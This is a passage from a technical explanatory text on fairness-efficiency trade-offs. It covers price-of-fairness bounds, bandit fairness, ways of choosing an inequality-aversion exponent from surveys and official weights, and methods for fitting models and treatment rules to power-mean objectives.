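Many decisions also involve a setting the planner can adjust gradually, such as the weights in a model. The average loss changes very little near its lowest point, so a small move away from that point barely raises it but can noticeably lower the worse-off group's loss. In the earlier example of an easy and a hard group, a power of 2 on loss raised the average by about 4%, compared with a general limit of 41% for two equal groups.

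### The price of dividing a resource

Operations researchers have studied the same question for benefits rather than losses. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011), in *The Price of Fairness*, define the price as the proportion of the maximum total benefit that a fair division gives up. They study two rules. Proportional fairness maximises the sum of the logarithms of the groups' benefits, which is the same as maximising their geometric mean. Max-min fairness makes the lowest benefit as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on.

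Suppose $n$ groups share a resource and each could get the same greatest benefit if the planner served it alone. Suppose also that the planner can mix any two divisions. Bertsimas and colleagues prove that the price is then at most

$$1 - \frac{2\sqrt{n} - 1}{n} \ \text{(proportional)}, \qquad 1 - \frac{4n}{(n+1)^2} \ \text{(max-min)}.$$

| Number of groups | Highest price, proportional fairness | Highest price, max-min fairness |
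|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 17.9% | 25% |
| 4 | 25% | 36% |
| 5 | 30.6% | 44.4% |
| 100 | 81% | 96% |

A communication network example reaches the max-min limit for five groups. Three links, each with a capacity of 1, lie end to end. Three local users need one link each, and two long-distance users need all three. Giving each link entirely to its local user produces a total of 3. Max-min fairness gives each of the five users a third of a link's capacity, for a total of 1.67, which is 44% less. The loss is large because every unit a long-distance user gets takes a unit from each of the three local users.

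*Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2025) lowers the limit for two groups under proportional fairness to 6.7%. In one case that reaches this limit, the groups' benefits are 1 and 0.268 when the planner maximises the total, and 0.683 and 0.5 under proportional fairness, so the total falls from 1.268 to 1.183. The paper also shows that the limit rises when the groups' maximum benefits differ, and is highest when one group's maximum is large and the others' are very small. Both rules judge each group's benefit relative to its own maximum, so they can take a large amount from the first group to give the others a small amount that is a large share of their maximum.

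Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012), in *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, extend the result to a family of rules that runs from the plain total to max-min fairness. Their parameter alpha is the inequality aversion that Atkinson called $\varepsilon$. It is zero for the plain total and 1 for proportional fairness. They also define a price of efficiency, the proportion by which the worst-off group's benefit falls short of what max-min fairness would give it. For four groups, their formulas give these limits:

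| Alpha | Highest loss of total benefit | Highest loss to the worst-off group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18% | 83% |
| 1 | 25% | 56% |
| 2 | 30% | 32% |
| max-min | 36% | none |

As with losses, raising $\alpha$ lowers the guaranteed share of the total and raises the worst-off group's guaranteed share of its max-min benefit. When the number of groups $n$ is large, the first share shrinks in proportion to $n^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$ and the second in proportion to $n^{-1/\alpha}$.

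The average performance given up in practice can be well below these limits or fairly close to them. When Bertsimas and colleagues rescheduled flights for four airlines on two days of bad weather, setting alpha to 2 gave up at most 7.6% of the possible reduction in flight delays. When they counted passengers' delays instead, it gave up as much as 27%, partly because two of the airlines carried more passengers per flight and so had more to gain.

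These percentages don't carry over to an objective that raises losses to a power, since a power mean of benefits and a power mean of losses can rank the same options differently. The limits also depend on whether we measure the reduction in average performance relative to benefits or losses. Bertsimas and colleagues give an example in which a planner can give everything to one of two people, for a benefit of 1, or split it, for a tiny benefit each. Max-min fairness chooses the split and gives up almost the whole benefit. If loss is 1 minus the benefit, the average loss rises from 0.5 to almost 1, which is within the factor-of-2 limit for two equal groups. So nearly all of the benefit can disappear even when the proportional rise in losses is limited. The example also assumes that the planner can't use a lottery. Tossing a coin for the whole resource would give each person an expected benefit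 of 0.5 without reducing the average.

### When accuracy and fairness conflict

A limit on how far average performance can fall doesn't determine which groups do worse. One group may do worse so that another can do better, or a fairness rule may harm both. Liang, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, analyze when harming both could be justified. In their model, an algorithm makes decisions about people in two groups, and each group has an average error. One pair of errors dominates another if neither group's error is higher and the gap between them is no wider, with at least one of these three quantities strictly smaller. The fairness-accuracy frontier is the set of achievable pairs that no other achievable pair dominates.

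The shape of this frontier depends on the inputs, the information that the algorithm uses. The inputs are group-balanced if the Red group has a lower error than the Blue group under the algorithm that is best for Red, and a higher error under the algorithm that is best for Blue. They are group-skewed if the same group has the lower error under both algorithms.

With balanced inputs, at every point on the frontier one group's error can fall only if the other's rises, so the only trade-off is between Red and Blue. Skewed inputs add a stretch to the frontier along which both errors rise while the gap between them narrows. *Algorithm Design* (2026), the version published in the *Journal of Political Economy*, concludes that reducing accuracy for both groups in the name of fairness is justified if and only if the inputs are skewed.

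At any finite exponent, the power objective never selects a point on the extra stretch, because it rules out levelling down. Some people would accept levelling down for more equality. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment in which 31% of subjects chose a more equal division of money even though another division would have given someone more and nobody less. A planner who agrees with those subjects needs a penalty on the gap between groups instead of a power mean.

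Skewed inputs still affect how much average performance the power objective gives up. Suppose the Blue group has the higher error under both algorithms. Minimax selects Blue's best algorithm, however much this harms Red, because that algorithm minimizes the higher of the two errors. With balanced inputs, minimax selects an algorithm that gives both groups the same error. In the example of an easy and a hard group, the inputs become skewed when the hard group's difficulty reaches 1.1, which is where minimax began to ignore the easy group entirely.

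The causes of difficulty help predict which case applies. Liang and colleagues show that inputs are skewed if the same prediction rule is right for both groups but one group's outcomes are noisier. Inputs are balanced if the groups are equally noisy and need different rules.

Restrictions on inputs also create shared decisions and so further reduce average performance. Liang and colleagues consider a policymaker who can ban or blur inputs while someone else, who cares only about accuracy, chooses the algorithm. In their model, banning group identity makes every policymaker worse off if and only if the remaining inputs are balanced. This holds whether the policymaker cares only about accuracy, only about the worst-off group, or mostly about the gap between groups. If the algorithm may use group identity, banning any other input relevant to the decision also makes every policymaker worse off.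 Otherwise, some policymakers could gain from banning an input such as test scores.

### The price of learning while deciding

So far the planner has known every group's loss under every option. A doctor testing new treatments has to learn which one works by giving them to patients, and the early patients bear most of the resulting harm. Statisticians call this a bandit problem. The usual aim is to maximise the average benefit over all patients. The average benefit then falls short of the best treatment's by an amount roughly proportional to $\sqrt{k/T}$, where $k$ is the number of treatments and $T$ the number of patients.

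In *Price of Fairness in Bandits* (2026), Sarkar, Dutta and Ray Chowdhury treat each patient as a group of one and replace the average with a power mean of the patients' expected benefits. They study negative exponents, written $-q$, so a larger $q$ means more aversion to inequality. (This $q$ is unrelated to the one that Li and colleagues use.) For $q$ up to 1, fairness to early patients doesn't change the rate, apart from logarithmic factors. Above 1, no method can guarantee a shortfall smaller than a constant times

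$$\frac{k^{q/2}}{\sqrt{T}}.$$

Ignoring constants, with ten treatments and $q = 2$ the shortfall is about 3.2 times as large as under the plain average, and the trial needs ten times as many patients to reduce it to the same level.

The proof uses a case in which one of the $k$ treatments works and the others do nothing. At the start, the doctor has a one in $k$ chance of choosing the working treatment, so an early patient's expected benefit is $1/k$ of what the treatment can give. The objective raises this benefit to the power $-q$, so that patient counts $k^q$ times as much as one who is certain to get the working treatment. The doctor also learns slowly at first, because the information from each patient is at most proportional to the chance that the doctor chose the working treatment.

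Earlier methods tried every treatment equally often in the early rounds, which kept this chance at $1/k$ for longer than necessary. Sarkar and colleagues instead put the treatments in a random order and try those near the front more often. Once they can tell from the data that some treatment has a positive benefit, they pair each risky trial with a use of that treatment. The shortfall of this method is within logarithmic factors of the unavoidable shortfall.

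The result assumes that no treatment does harm on average. It uses each patient's expected benefit before the random choice of treatment, so a patient who had a fair chance but was unlucky doesn't count as badly served. The large loss in average performance comes from expected benefits close to zero, which dominate a power mean with a negative exponent. A single patient can't dominate the score in this way when losses are bounded above and $p$ is finite.

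Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, give an example with two groups of patients that can both use an inferior treatment, while each also has a better one of its own. Both groups need trials of the shared treatment to be sure that it is inferior. The policy with the lowest total regret gives all of these trials to the group that loses less from each one, and the other group benefits from the results without taking part.

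A made-up example shows what different rules do. Suppose each trial of the shared treatment causes a loss of 0.1 for a patient in group A and 0.2 for a patient in group B. Group A needs 400 trials to be sure which of its two treatments is better, because they are close, and group B needs 100. Trials in either group count toward both totals.

| Rule | Trials by A | Trials by B | A's regret | B's regret | Total regret |
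|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each group learns alone | 400 | 100 | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Lowest total regret | 400 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Nash solution | 350 | 50 | 35 | 10 | 45 |
| Power 2 on regret | 320 | 80 | 32 | 16 | 48 |
| Minimax regret | 267 | 133 | 27 | 27 | 53 |

Under the policy with the lowest total regret, group A gains nothing from cooperating. Baek and Farias prove that policies of this kind are unfair in the same way under broad conditions. They recommend the Nash solution, which maximises the product of the groups' gains, where a group's gain is the reduction in its regret compared with what it would have had alone. With $G$ groups, the Nash solution is guaranteed to keep a share of order $1/\sqrt{G}$ of the total gain from cooperation. In the table, it keeps 15 of the 20 units.

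Raising regret to the power 2 spreads it more evenly across groups than the Nash solution does, but gives up slightly more average performance. It also ignores what each group could have achieved alone. At $p = 3$, group B's regret is 20.9, which is higher than if B left the joint trial and learned by itself. A planner who needs the groups' consent therefore has to compare each group's regret in the joint trial with its regret alone, or limit the exponent to about 2.7 in this example.

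## Choosing the exponent

A planner can use the worst-case limits to work out how far average performance could drop at a given exponent. Whether that drop is acceptable depends on how much more a loss should count when it falls on a group that is already doing badly. The planner can decide this directly, by stating how much extra loss for a better-off group they would accept to reduce a worse-off group's loss by a given amount, or use a value that researchers or governments have arrived at for incomes or health. Alternatively, an analyst can fit the objective at several exponents and let the decision-makers compare the results.

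### Asking for an exchange rate

Suppose two groups of equal size have losses $L_1$ and $L_2$, and the first group is worse off. Because of the marginal weights, a planner with exponent $p$ accepts up to $(L_1/L_2)^{p-1}$ units of extra loss in the better-off group to spare the worse-off group one unit. A planner who can name the highest acceptable rate, $k$, has therefore chosen an exponent:

$$p = 1 + \frac{\ln k}{\ln (L_1/L_2)}.$$

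If the planner would accept a 3-unit increase in the smaller loss for a 1-unit decrease in the larger one when the larger loss is double the smaller, $p$ is about 2.6. The same trade-off implies a different exponent when the ratio of the losses is different.

| Extra loss accepted to spare one unit | Worse-off group's loss is 1.5 times the other | 2 times | 4 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
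| 2 | 2.7 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 3.7 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 6.7 | 4.3 | 2.7 |

One question is therefore not enough to choose the exponent. A planner with an exponent of 2.6 has to accept 9 for 1 when one loss is four times the other. If the planner's limit is 3 for 1 there as well, no single exponent fits both answers, and the planner is left with a range from 1.8 to 2.6.

The formula, like the marginal weights behind it, applies only to small changes. Suppose the losses are 1 and 2, and the planner would be only just willing to accept a rise from 1 to 1.3 in exchange for a fall from 2 to 1.9. The ratio is again 3 to 1, but the exponent that makes the two outcomes equally bad is about 3.1 rather than the value the formula gives. The question put to the planner should use changes as large as those the decision would cause.

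If the groups differ in size, the rate is simpler to state for total loss, summed over people. The group weights then cancel, and the rate is $(L_1/L_2)^{p-1}$ whatever the sizes. For example, if a group of 100 people has twice the average loss of a group of 900, then at $p = 2.6$ the planner would accept about 3 extra units of total loss in the larger group for each unit spared in the smaller one. In averages, this means raising the larger group's loss by about a third of a unit to cut the smaller group's by 1.

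In the mentoring programme, an analyst can ask the official, without mentioning exponents, at what ratio of the two groups' regrets the official would stop withdrawing mentors. Each time the official withdraws mentors at random, low-SES pupils lose about 2.5 units of improvement for each unit of harm that higher-SES pupils avoid. This rate is the same at every share of pupils mentored, and the exponent determines when the official stops. At $p = 2$ the official stops when the higher-SES group's regret is 2.5 times the low-SES group's, at $p = 3$ when it is 1.6 times, and at $p = 1.5$ when it is about 6 times. An official who would stop at twice the regret has an exponent of 2.3.

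Questions about regret become difficult when one group has almost none. If the official mentors 99% of pupils, the higher-SES regret is 34 times the low-SES regret, so a planner at $p = 2$ would accept 34 units of extra low-SES regret to remove one unit of higher-SES regret. Few people who chose $p = 2$ from a question about doubled losses would have had that trade in mind.

### Values from surveys and experiments

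Economists usually report inequality aversion as Atkinson's $\varepsilon$, where zero means no aversion. For losses the corresponding exponent is $p = 1 + \varepsilon$.

In a leaky-bucket experiment, people decide how much money they would accept losing when income is moved from a richer person to a poorer one. Someone who approves of taking 100 from a person with twice the recipient's income, even if only 50 arrives, has an $\varepsilon$ of at least 1, or a $p$ of at least 2. According to the literature review in *How does exposure to COVID-19 influence health and income inequality aversion?*, such experiments give values of $\varepsilon$ close to zero, so $p$ is close to 1. Experiments in which people choose among whole income distributions, for example on behalf of an imaginary grandchild, give much larger values.

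Surveys about health give larger values still. Robson, Asaria and colleagues (2016), in *Eliciting the Level of Health Inequality Aversion in England*, told 244 people that the richest fifth can expect 74 years in full health and the poorest fifth 62. The respondents then answered seven questions, each a choice between two programmes. Programme A always added seven years for the richest and three for the poorest. Programme B always added three for the richest, while its gain for the poorest started at eight and fell with each question. About 82% would give up some total health to reduce the gap. The median $\varepsilon$ was 10.95, which gives a year for the poorest fifth about seven times the weight of a year for the richest.

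Shimamoto, Doran and Cookson (2026), in *Public preferences for reducing health inequality in the US*, put nearly the same questions to Americans, with assumed starting points of 58 and 72 years. The median $\varepsilon$ was 9.1 and the weight again about seven. But the median describes few of the respondents:

- Of the 440 people with usable answers, 33% favoured the richest fifth even when that lowered total health. Their $\varepsilon$ is negative, so their exponent for losses is below 1.
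- Another 41% chose Programme B even when it left the richest worse off and the poorest no better off. This is levelling down, which no finite exponent permits.
- Only 35 people, or 8%, gave the median pattern of answers.

Some of this polarisation may come from careless answering. About 65% of the 440 chose the same programme in all seven questions, which is the quickest way through the survey. Shimamoto and colleagues had already excluded more than half of the 965 respondents for inconsistent answers. Median aversion was also lower, at 4.5 instead of 9.1, among the 104 people who spent at least 15 minutes on the questionnaire, not counting the explanatory video.

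The median answers also don't set an upper limit on $\varepsilon$. The median American chose Programme B whenever it gave the poorest fifth more than A did, and switched to A when both gave them three years. Anyone with an $\varepsilon$ above 6.2 would answer that way. The published 9.1 comes from assuming the switch happened halfway between two questions. The English median follows the same pattern, which in that case fits any value above about 7.4.

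This matters in Robson and colleagues' example, where a health service can spend a fixed budget either on reminding everyone about bowel cancer screening or on reminders aimed at the poorest areas. Reminding everyone gains 4,000 healthy years per 100,000 people, and the targeted reminders gain 3,850. The targeted reminders are the better choice when $\varepsilon$ exceeds 8. The published median is above 8, but the answers behind it would also fit a value just below.

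### Official weights

Some governments have set an exponent for incomes. *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the UK government's guide to appraising spending, weights a group's gains by the ratio of the national median income to the group's median income, raised to the power 1.3. An extra £1,000 for a group whose median income is half the national median then counts as about £2,460. Analysts must show the weighted results next to the unweighted ones.

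The United States adopted a similar value and then dropped it. In 2023 the Office of Management and Budget revised Circular A-4, its guidance on analysing regulations, to recommend 1.4 for agencies that weighted costs and benefits by income (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, 2025, *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). Agencies still had to produce the traditional estimates, and were told not to treat the weighted ones as primary if they were less informative. In January 2025 a White House executive order, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), directed the office to revoke the revision and restore the 2003 version, which it did in February. This removed the option of income-based weights, which *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (2025) lists among the 2023 revision's additions.

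The table converts these values to $p$ and shows the share of pupils whom the official in the mentoring example would mentor at each.

| Source of the value | $\varepsilon$ | $p$ | Share mentored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky-bucket experiments on income | about 0 | about 1 | about 100% |
| UK weights, 2026 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 85% |
| US weights, 2023 to 2025 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 85% |
| US health survey, median | 9.1 | 10.1 | 76% |
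| English health survey, median | 10.95 | about 12 | 76% |

No exponent can take the share below 74%, so the borrowed values produce almost the full range of possible shares. The planner can't use them to choose an exponent without a reason to prefer one of them.

### Why borrowed values may not fit

The income values mostly don't measure aversion to inequality. The UK's 1.3 estimates how quickly extra money loses its value to the person who receives it, which gives no reason to treat a gap in error rates or test scores the same way. The UK weight also works more like a group weight than an exponent, because it depends on a group's income, which is the same whichever option the planner chooses. Under a power objective, a group's influence falls as its loss falls.

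The health values depend on how the researchers measured health. An $\varepsilon$ of 10.95 looks extreme because 74 is only 1.19 times 62, so a weight of seven requires a large exponent. Measuring health as a loss, such as the number of years each group falls short of a target, makes the ratio larger and the exponent smaller.

| Measure of health | Poorest fifth | Richest fifth | Exponent $p$ for a weight of seven |
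|---|---|---|---|
| Years short of 80 | 18 | 6 | 2.8 |
| Years short of 90 | 28 | 16 | 4.5 |
| Years short of 100 | 38 | 26 | 6.1 |

Using $p = 12$ for losses of 1 and 2 would mean accepting almost 2,000 units of harm to the better-off group to spare the worse-off group one unit, which the survey's respondents never endorsed. The exponential form avoids this problem because it depends on the difference between the groups, which is 12 years under every measure. Robson and colleagues estimate its parameter at 0.15 per year of health, which is useful only for losses measured in healthy years.

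People's views also vary with what is at stake. Two studies reviewed in *How does exposure to COVID-19 influence health and income inequality aversion?* found that people cared more about income inequality than health inequality, although the estimates of $\varepsilon$ for health are far higher than the official values for income. The size of $\varepsilon$ is therefore a poor guide to how strongly people feel about inequality. When the benefit to each person was very large, respondents in *Eliciting Distributive Preferences in Health Care Resource Allocation* sometimes preferred an unequal distribution, with the benefit concentrated on a few people rather than spread thinly.

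In the health surveys, the group with worse health was also poorer. Shimamoto and colleagues note that people are generally more averse to health gaps between rich and poor than to gaps between groups whose social position they don't know. Applying an exponent from these surveys to regret could reverse what respondents wanted. Kitagawa and colleagues point out that a policy can spread welfare evenly and regret unevenly, or the reverse. In the mentoring programme, an exponent taken from a survey about helping the poor would shift the decision in favour of the better-off pupils, who have the larger regret.

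### Comparing several exponents

An analyst can fit the objective at several exponents, say 1, 1.5, 2, 3 and 10, and show the outcomes to whoever is responsible for the decision before choosing one. The comparison should give each group's loss and the average loss in ordinary units. Power means are not comparable across exponents, because they rise with $p$ even when the decision stays the same.

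*Population-Robust Feature Selection via Generalized Welfare Optimization* lets the user set alpha, the exponent on benefits. Its main comparisons fix alpha at 0, which gives the geometric mean, and weight all populations equally. If one population has half the benefit of another, its marginal weight is twice as large at alpha = 0 and four times as large at alpha = −1. Raising losses to the power $p = 2$ or $p = 3$ gives the same two ratios when one population's loss is twice another's.

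The paper then varies alpha from 1 to −1 and reports the average and the lowest gain in accuracy on data that the method had not used. Across eight sets of populations, lowering alpha from 0 to −1 changed the average gain by less than 0.001 and raised the lowest by about 11%. In one application, the method selected six signals from online symptom searches to estimate COVID-19 hospital admissions in 43 US states. As alpha fell from 1 to −1, the average gain stayed near 0.64 while the worst-served state's gain rose from about 0.16 to 0.22. A planner could choose a low alpha here without having to defend its exact value, because protecting the worst-served state barely changed the average gain. But a planner who chooses an exponent this way needs fresh data to report how well it performs, since the best of several results is partly luck.

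An exponent can also make an objective sound more severe than it is. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, study how to train a language model on people's preferences when the budget covers human answers for only a fifth of the comparisons and AI systems must guess the rest. They compare the plain average with an objective that uses an exponent of −5 on benefits, but they add 0.5 to every benefit first. As a result, a person with a benefit of 0.6 counts 2.7 times as much as one with 0.8, instead of 5.6 times.

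Ding and colleagues also set a group's importance separately from the exponent. Their second objective gives double weight to a designated tenth of the people, however well the training data already represent them. Weighting a group directly is clearer than raising the exponent in the hope that the group will benefit. However, if one allocation is best for the worst-served person, a sufficiently extreme exponent leads to that allocation whatever the weights, and the designated group loses its priority.

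### Choosing after seeing who wins

Once people know which group gains from a higher exponent, they can choose the exponent to get the result they want. In the mentoring example, an official who wants to mentor 90% of pupils can cite $p = 1.8$, one who prefers 85% can cite 2.4, and one who prefers 80% can cite 3.9. All three values look reasonable, and the choice would appear technical.

A planner can still legitimately revise the exponent after seeing results. For example, a planner who named a rate of 3 for 1 may realise from the results that it was too high. A useful test is whether the planner would keep the new exponent if the two groups changed places, and would use it for the next decision, where a different group may gain. If the planner's real reason is that one group deserves priority, giving that group a larger weight makes that explicit. Writing down the exponent, or a range and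 the reasons for it, before fitting anything makes later changes visible.

A range of exponents is often enough to make a decision. *The Green Book 2026* requires analysts to calculate switching values, the points at which a change in an assumption would alter the decision, and they can calculate one for the exponent too. In the earlier example of two classifiers, the one with equal error rates was better at any exponent above about 1.36, so a planner whose range is 1.5 to 3 can choose it without narrowing the range. In the mentoring example, the same range gives shares from 95% to 82%. The official has to pick a number, but the statistical uncertainty in the trial's estimates can move the share by more than these 13 percentage points.

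### The convenience of p = 2

Many analysts square the losses. Kitagawa and colleagues use an exponent of 2 "for tractability" when they estimate rules from data, and say that other values would work similarly but with more technicalities. Squaring regret turns the problem into a form of weighted least squares, which has an explicit solution. Tractability is a good reason to square when the aim is to demonstrate a method, as it is in their paper.

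A planner choosing an exponent for a real decision also has to accept the exchange rate it implies. At $p = 2$ the rate equals the ratio of the losses, so a group with ten times the loss counts ten times as much. Many people may find this reasonable, and it is easy to explain. However, $p = 2$ gives no extra priority to differences among the worst off, which requires an exponent above 2.

The planner should also check how much would change at nearby exponents. In the mentoring example, an official whose true exponent is 3 loses little by using 2, since mentoring 88% of pupils instead of 82% raises the power mean at $p = 3$ by only about 2%. For an official who cares only about the average, using 2 raises average regret by 18%, as calculated earlier. Squaring is therefore a safe shortcut for someone who has already decided that inequality matters, but not a neutral default. It is least safe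 for yes-or-no decisions with a switching value close to 2. If that value were 2.2, squaring would lead to one decision and the exponent implied by the UK's official weights, 2.3, would lead to the other.

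## Fitting a model or policy to the objective

After a planner chooses the groups, the measure of loss and the exponent, an analyst still has to find the decision with the lowest score. The analyst has to estimate the group losses from data, and raising an estimate to a power magnifies its errors. Prediction models and treatment rules need different methods, but both are least reliable for small groups.

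### Training a model step by step

Most prediction models learn by gradient descent. The gradient of a loss is the list of slopes that show how fast the loss would rise if each of the model's settings increased slightly, so moving the settings a short way against the gradient lowers the loss. With a power objective, one round of training goes as follows:

1. Calculate each group's average loss $L_i$ under the current model, and the gradient $G_i$ of that loss.
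2. Multiply each gradient by $w_i L_i^{p-1}$, the group's marginal weight.
3. Add up the results and move the settings a short way in the opposite direction.
4. Repeat with the new losses until the settings stop changing.

Large exponents make these steps unstable. In the earlier example of an easy and a hard group, the hard group's gradient at $x = 0.5$ counts 3.6 times as much as the easy group's at $p = 2$, and about 95,000 times as much at $p = 10$. The overall length of the step also changes, because a loss of 2 gets a weight of 512 at $p = 10$. A step size that suits one exponent can therefore be far too large for another.

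Li and colleagues handle this by dividing by an estimate of how quickly the weighted gradient changes. In the notation used here, their rule changes the settings by

$$-\,\frac{\sum_i L_i^{p-1} G_i}{\sum_i \left[ C L_i^{p-1} + (p-1) L_i^{p-2} \lVert G_i \rVert^2 \right]}.$$

The constant $C$ limits how fast the gradient of the unpowered loss can change. The first term in the denominator multiplies $C$ by the group's loss-dependent weight, and the second accounts for how that weight changes with the loss. The objective's fixed group weights don't appear because the method picks the groups for each round at random, with probabilities equal to those weights. At $p = 1$ the denominator is just $C$ times the number of groups, so an analyst can find a good $C$ by trial and error there and reuse it at every other exponent.

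The table shows the results of both methods on the two-group example at $p = 10$, where the best setting is 0.86. The fixed step length is the one that reaches the best setting in one step at $p = 1$.

| Step | x with the fixed step length | x with the rule of Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.86 |

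The fixed step overshoots, so $x$ jumps from one end of its range to the other forever. Minimising the power mean, which includes the root, helps a little because no group's weight can then exceed 1. But with the same step length, $x$ would still jump between about 0.45 and 0.96.

In tests by Li and colleagues, the rule worked about as well as a fixed step length tuned for the exponent in use. They warn that larger exponents may slow training, though they saw no significant slowdown at the exponents they chose, from 1.001 to 6. The rule measures the rate of change only at the current settings, so a step can still overshoot. Xu and Dolatabadi (2025), in *A Flexible Fairness Framework with Surrogate Loss Reweighting for Addressing Sociodemographic Disparities*, criticise the method for lacking a proof that training converges.

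### Why small batches distort the weights

To save time, analysts usually calculate each step from a small random batch of records. This adds noise to the gradient. With a power objective, unlike the plain average, it also adds bias, so the batch gradient is wrong even on average.

Suppose one case in ten in a group has a loss of 10 and the others have none, so the average loss is 1 and the variance is 9. At $p = 3$ the group's weight is the square of its average loss, which is 1. The expected square of a batch average is the square of the true average plus the variance divided by the batch size, so the estimated weight averages 2 with batches of nine cases and 1.1 with batches of 90. At exponents between 1 and 2, the estimated weight is too small on average. At $p = 2$ the estimated weight is right on average, but its product with the gradient is still biased because a batch with unusually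 hard cases tends to have both a high loss and a large gradient.

One remedy is to calculate the weight from all the group's records. Another is to use separate batches for the weight and the gradient. At $p = 2$, this takes one batch for each. At $p = 3$, it takes two batches for the two factors of the weight and a third for the gradient. Using separate batches removes the bias but makes each step noisier.

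Phones that train a shared model should exchange as few messages as possible, so Li and colleagues needed a method that could still use small batches. In each round, every selected phone calculates its loss on all its own data, then takes many ordinary small-batch steps. The method treats the total change in the phone's model settings as if it were a gradient and weights it by the loss from the start of the round. This heuristic usually needed fewer rounds than sending one exact gradient per round. It was slower on an artificial dataset whose devices differed greatly, possibly because the phones' models drifted too far apart between messages.

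Xu and Dolatabadi avoid the bias by raising each case's loss, plus one, to a power before averaging within the group. The objective is then an ordinary average over cases, so small batches work. But this changes the objective, which now also penalises unevenness within groups. As the exponent grows, the worst case dominates instead of the worst-off group, and that case may be a recording error. Without the added one, the objective matches that of Li and colleagues only when all members of a group have the same loss, although Xu and Dolatabadi state the match without this condition.

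### Estimating a treatment rule from squared regret

For treatment rules, squaring regret makes gradient descent unnecessary. As explained earlier, the best fraction of a class to treat at $p = 2$ is the share of the total squared effect that comes from people who gain. If $s_i$ is the share of the class in group $i$ and $t_i$ is the average effect on that group, this is

$$f = \frac{\sum_{i:\, t_i > 0} s_i t_i^2}{\sum_i s_i t_i^2}.$$

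This is a weighted average, with weights $s_i t_i^2$, of a one for each group that gains and a zero for each group that loses. Weighted least squares, a standard statistical method, calculates such averages. It can also fit a smooth rule that depends on something continuous, such as age.

Kitagawa and colleagues estimate the rule in six steps:

1. They split the data into several parts, five in their applications, and set one part aside.
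2. From the other parts, they learn to predict a person's outcome with and without treatment, using every recorded characteristic. The difference between the two predictions is the person's estimated effect.
3. They apply these predictions to the people in the part they set aside, and repeat the process for each part.
4. They square each person's estimated effect and correct the square for prediction errors.
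5. They fit the rule by weighted least squares, using only the characteristics that the rule may depend on. The target is 1 for people with a positive estimated effect and 0 for everyone else, and the weights are the corrected squares.
6. They trim the results, so that fractions below 0 become 0 and fractions above 1 become 1.

The correction compares each person's actual outcome with the prediction. If $\hat t$ is the estimated effect and $\pi$ the probability of getting the treatment, it adds

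$$\frac{2\hat t}{\pi} \times (\text{outcome} - \text{prediction})$$

to the square of each treated person. For untreated people it subtracts the same expression with $1 - \pi$ in place of $\pi$.

Suppose half the people in a trial get the treatment, and the model predicts an outcome of 3 with treatment and 2 without. The predicted effect is 1, and so is its square. The true averages are 3.5 and 2, so the true effect is 1.5 and its square is 2.25. Treated people's outcomes are 0.5 higher than predicted on average, so the correction adds an average of 2 to their squares. Because they are half of the sample, the overall average rises from 1 to 2. The remaining error, 0.25, is the square of the 0.5 error in the predicted effect. When the analyst knows the probability of treatment, the correction always leaves an error of this form, which is small if the predictions are good.

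The correction adds noise. In this example, a treated person with an outcome of 2 gets a corrected square of 1 + 4 × (2 − 3) = −3. Negative weights like this can leave the least-squares problem without a minimum, but Kitagawa and colleagues prove that such a failure becomes very unlikely as the sample grows, if the predictions are good enough.

They also prove that the fitted rule's expected squared regret exceeds the lowest possible value by an amount that shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of people in the data. Four times as much data then cuts the excess to a quarter, whereas the usual proof methods for treatment rules would guarantee only a halving. The reason is that squared regret is almost flat near its lowest point. Errors in the fitted fractions shrink like $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the harm they do depends on their squares. The main conditions are:

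- Treatment in the data was as good as random among people with the same recorded characteristics, and everyone had a real chance of either option.
- Outcomes have upper and lower limits.
- The best rule has the form that the analyst fits, with a fixed number of settings. Otherwise, the result applies to the best rule of that form.
- The average squared error of the predicted outcomes shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$, and its product with the average squared error of the estimated correction factors shrinks faster than $1/n$.

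The result applies to large samples but gives no minimum size. Kitagawa and colleagues also doubt whether the correction is always worth the noise it adds. The alternative is to use the uncorrected squares, which are never negative. This generally leaves a larger bias when parts of the data are held out. They suspect that some prediction methods would have a bias as small as the corrected version's without held-out parts, but they leave the question open.

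### Adding a limit on places

If there are too few places, the analyst can add the limit to the least-squares problem. For class $j$, let $a_j$ be the average squared effect and $b_j$ the part of it that comes from people who gain. Without a limit, the best fraction is $b_j / a_j$. Kitagawa and colleagues show that with a binding limit it becomes

$$f_j = \frac{b_j}{a_j} - \frac{\lambda}{2 a_j},$$

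or zero for the classes with the smallest $b_j$ if this would be negative. The number $\lambda$ is the same for every class and is just large enough to make the places suffice.

Suppose there are two classes of equal size. In class 1, treatment helps 75% of people by 2 and harms the rest by 2. In class 2, it helps 90% by 1 and harms the rest by 1. Without a limit on treatment, squared regret is lowest when 75% of class 1 and 90% of class 2 are treated. If only half of the population can be treated, these fractions fall to 62% and 38%. Class 2 loses far more because its effects are smaller, so leaving its members untreated adds less squared regret. With $p = 1$, the planner would treat only class 1, which has the higher average gain.

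The $1/n$ result doesn't cover this case, because an analyst working from a sample can't be sure whether the limit is binding.

### Job training and stroke treatment

Kitagawa and colleagues applied the method to a US study of the Job Training Partnership Act, which covered 9,223 applicants. A lottery gave about two-thirds of them access to training and help finding work, and the outcome was their earnings over the next 30 months. The data include gender, race and marital status, but the rule could use only years of schooling and previous earnings, which Kitagawa and colleagues divided into nine brackets.

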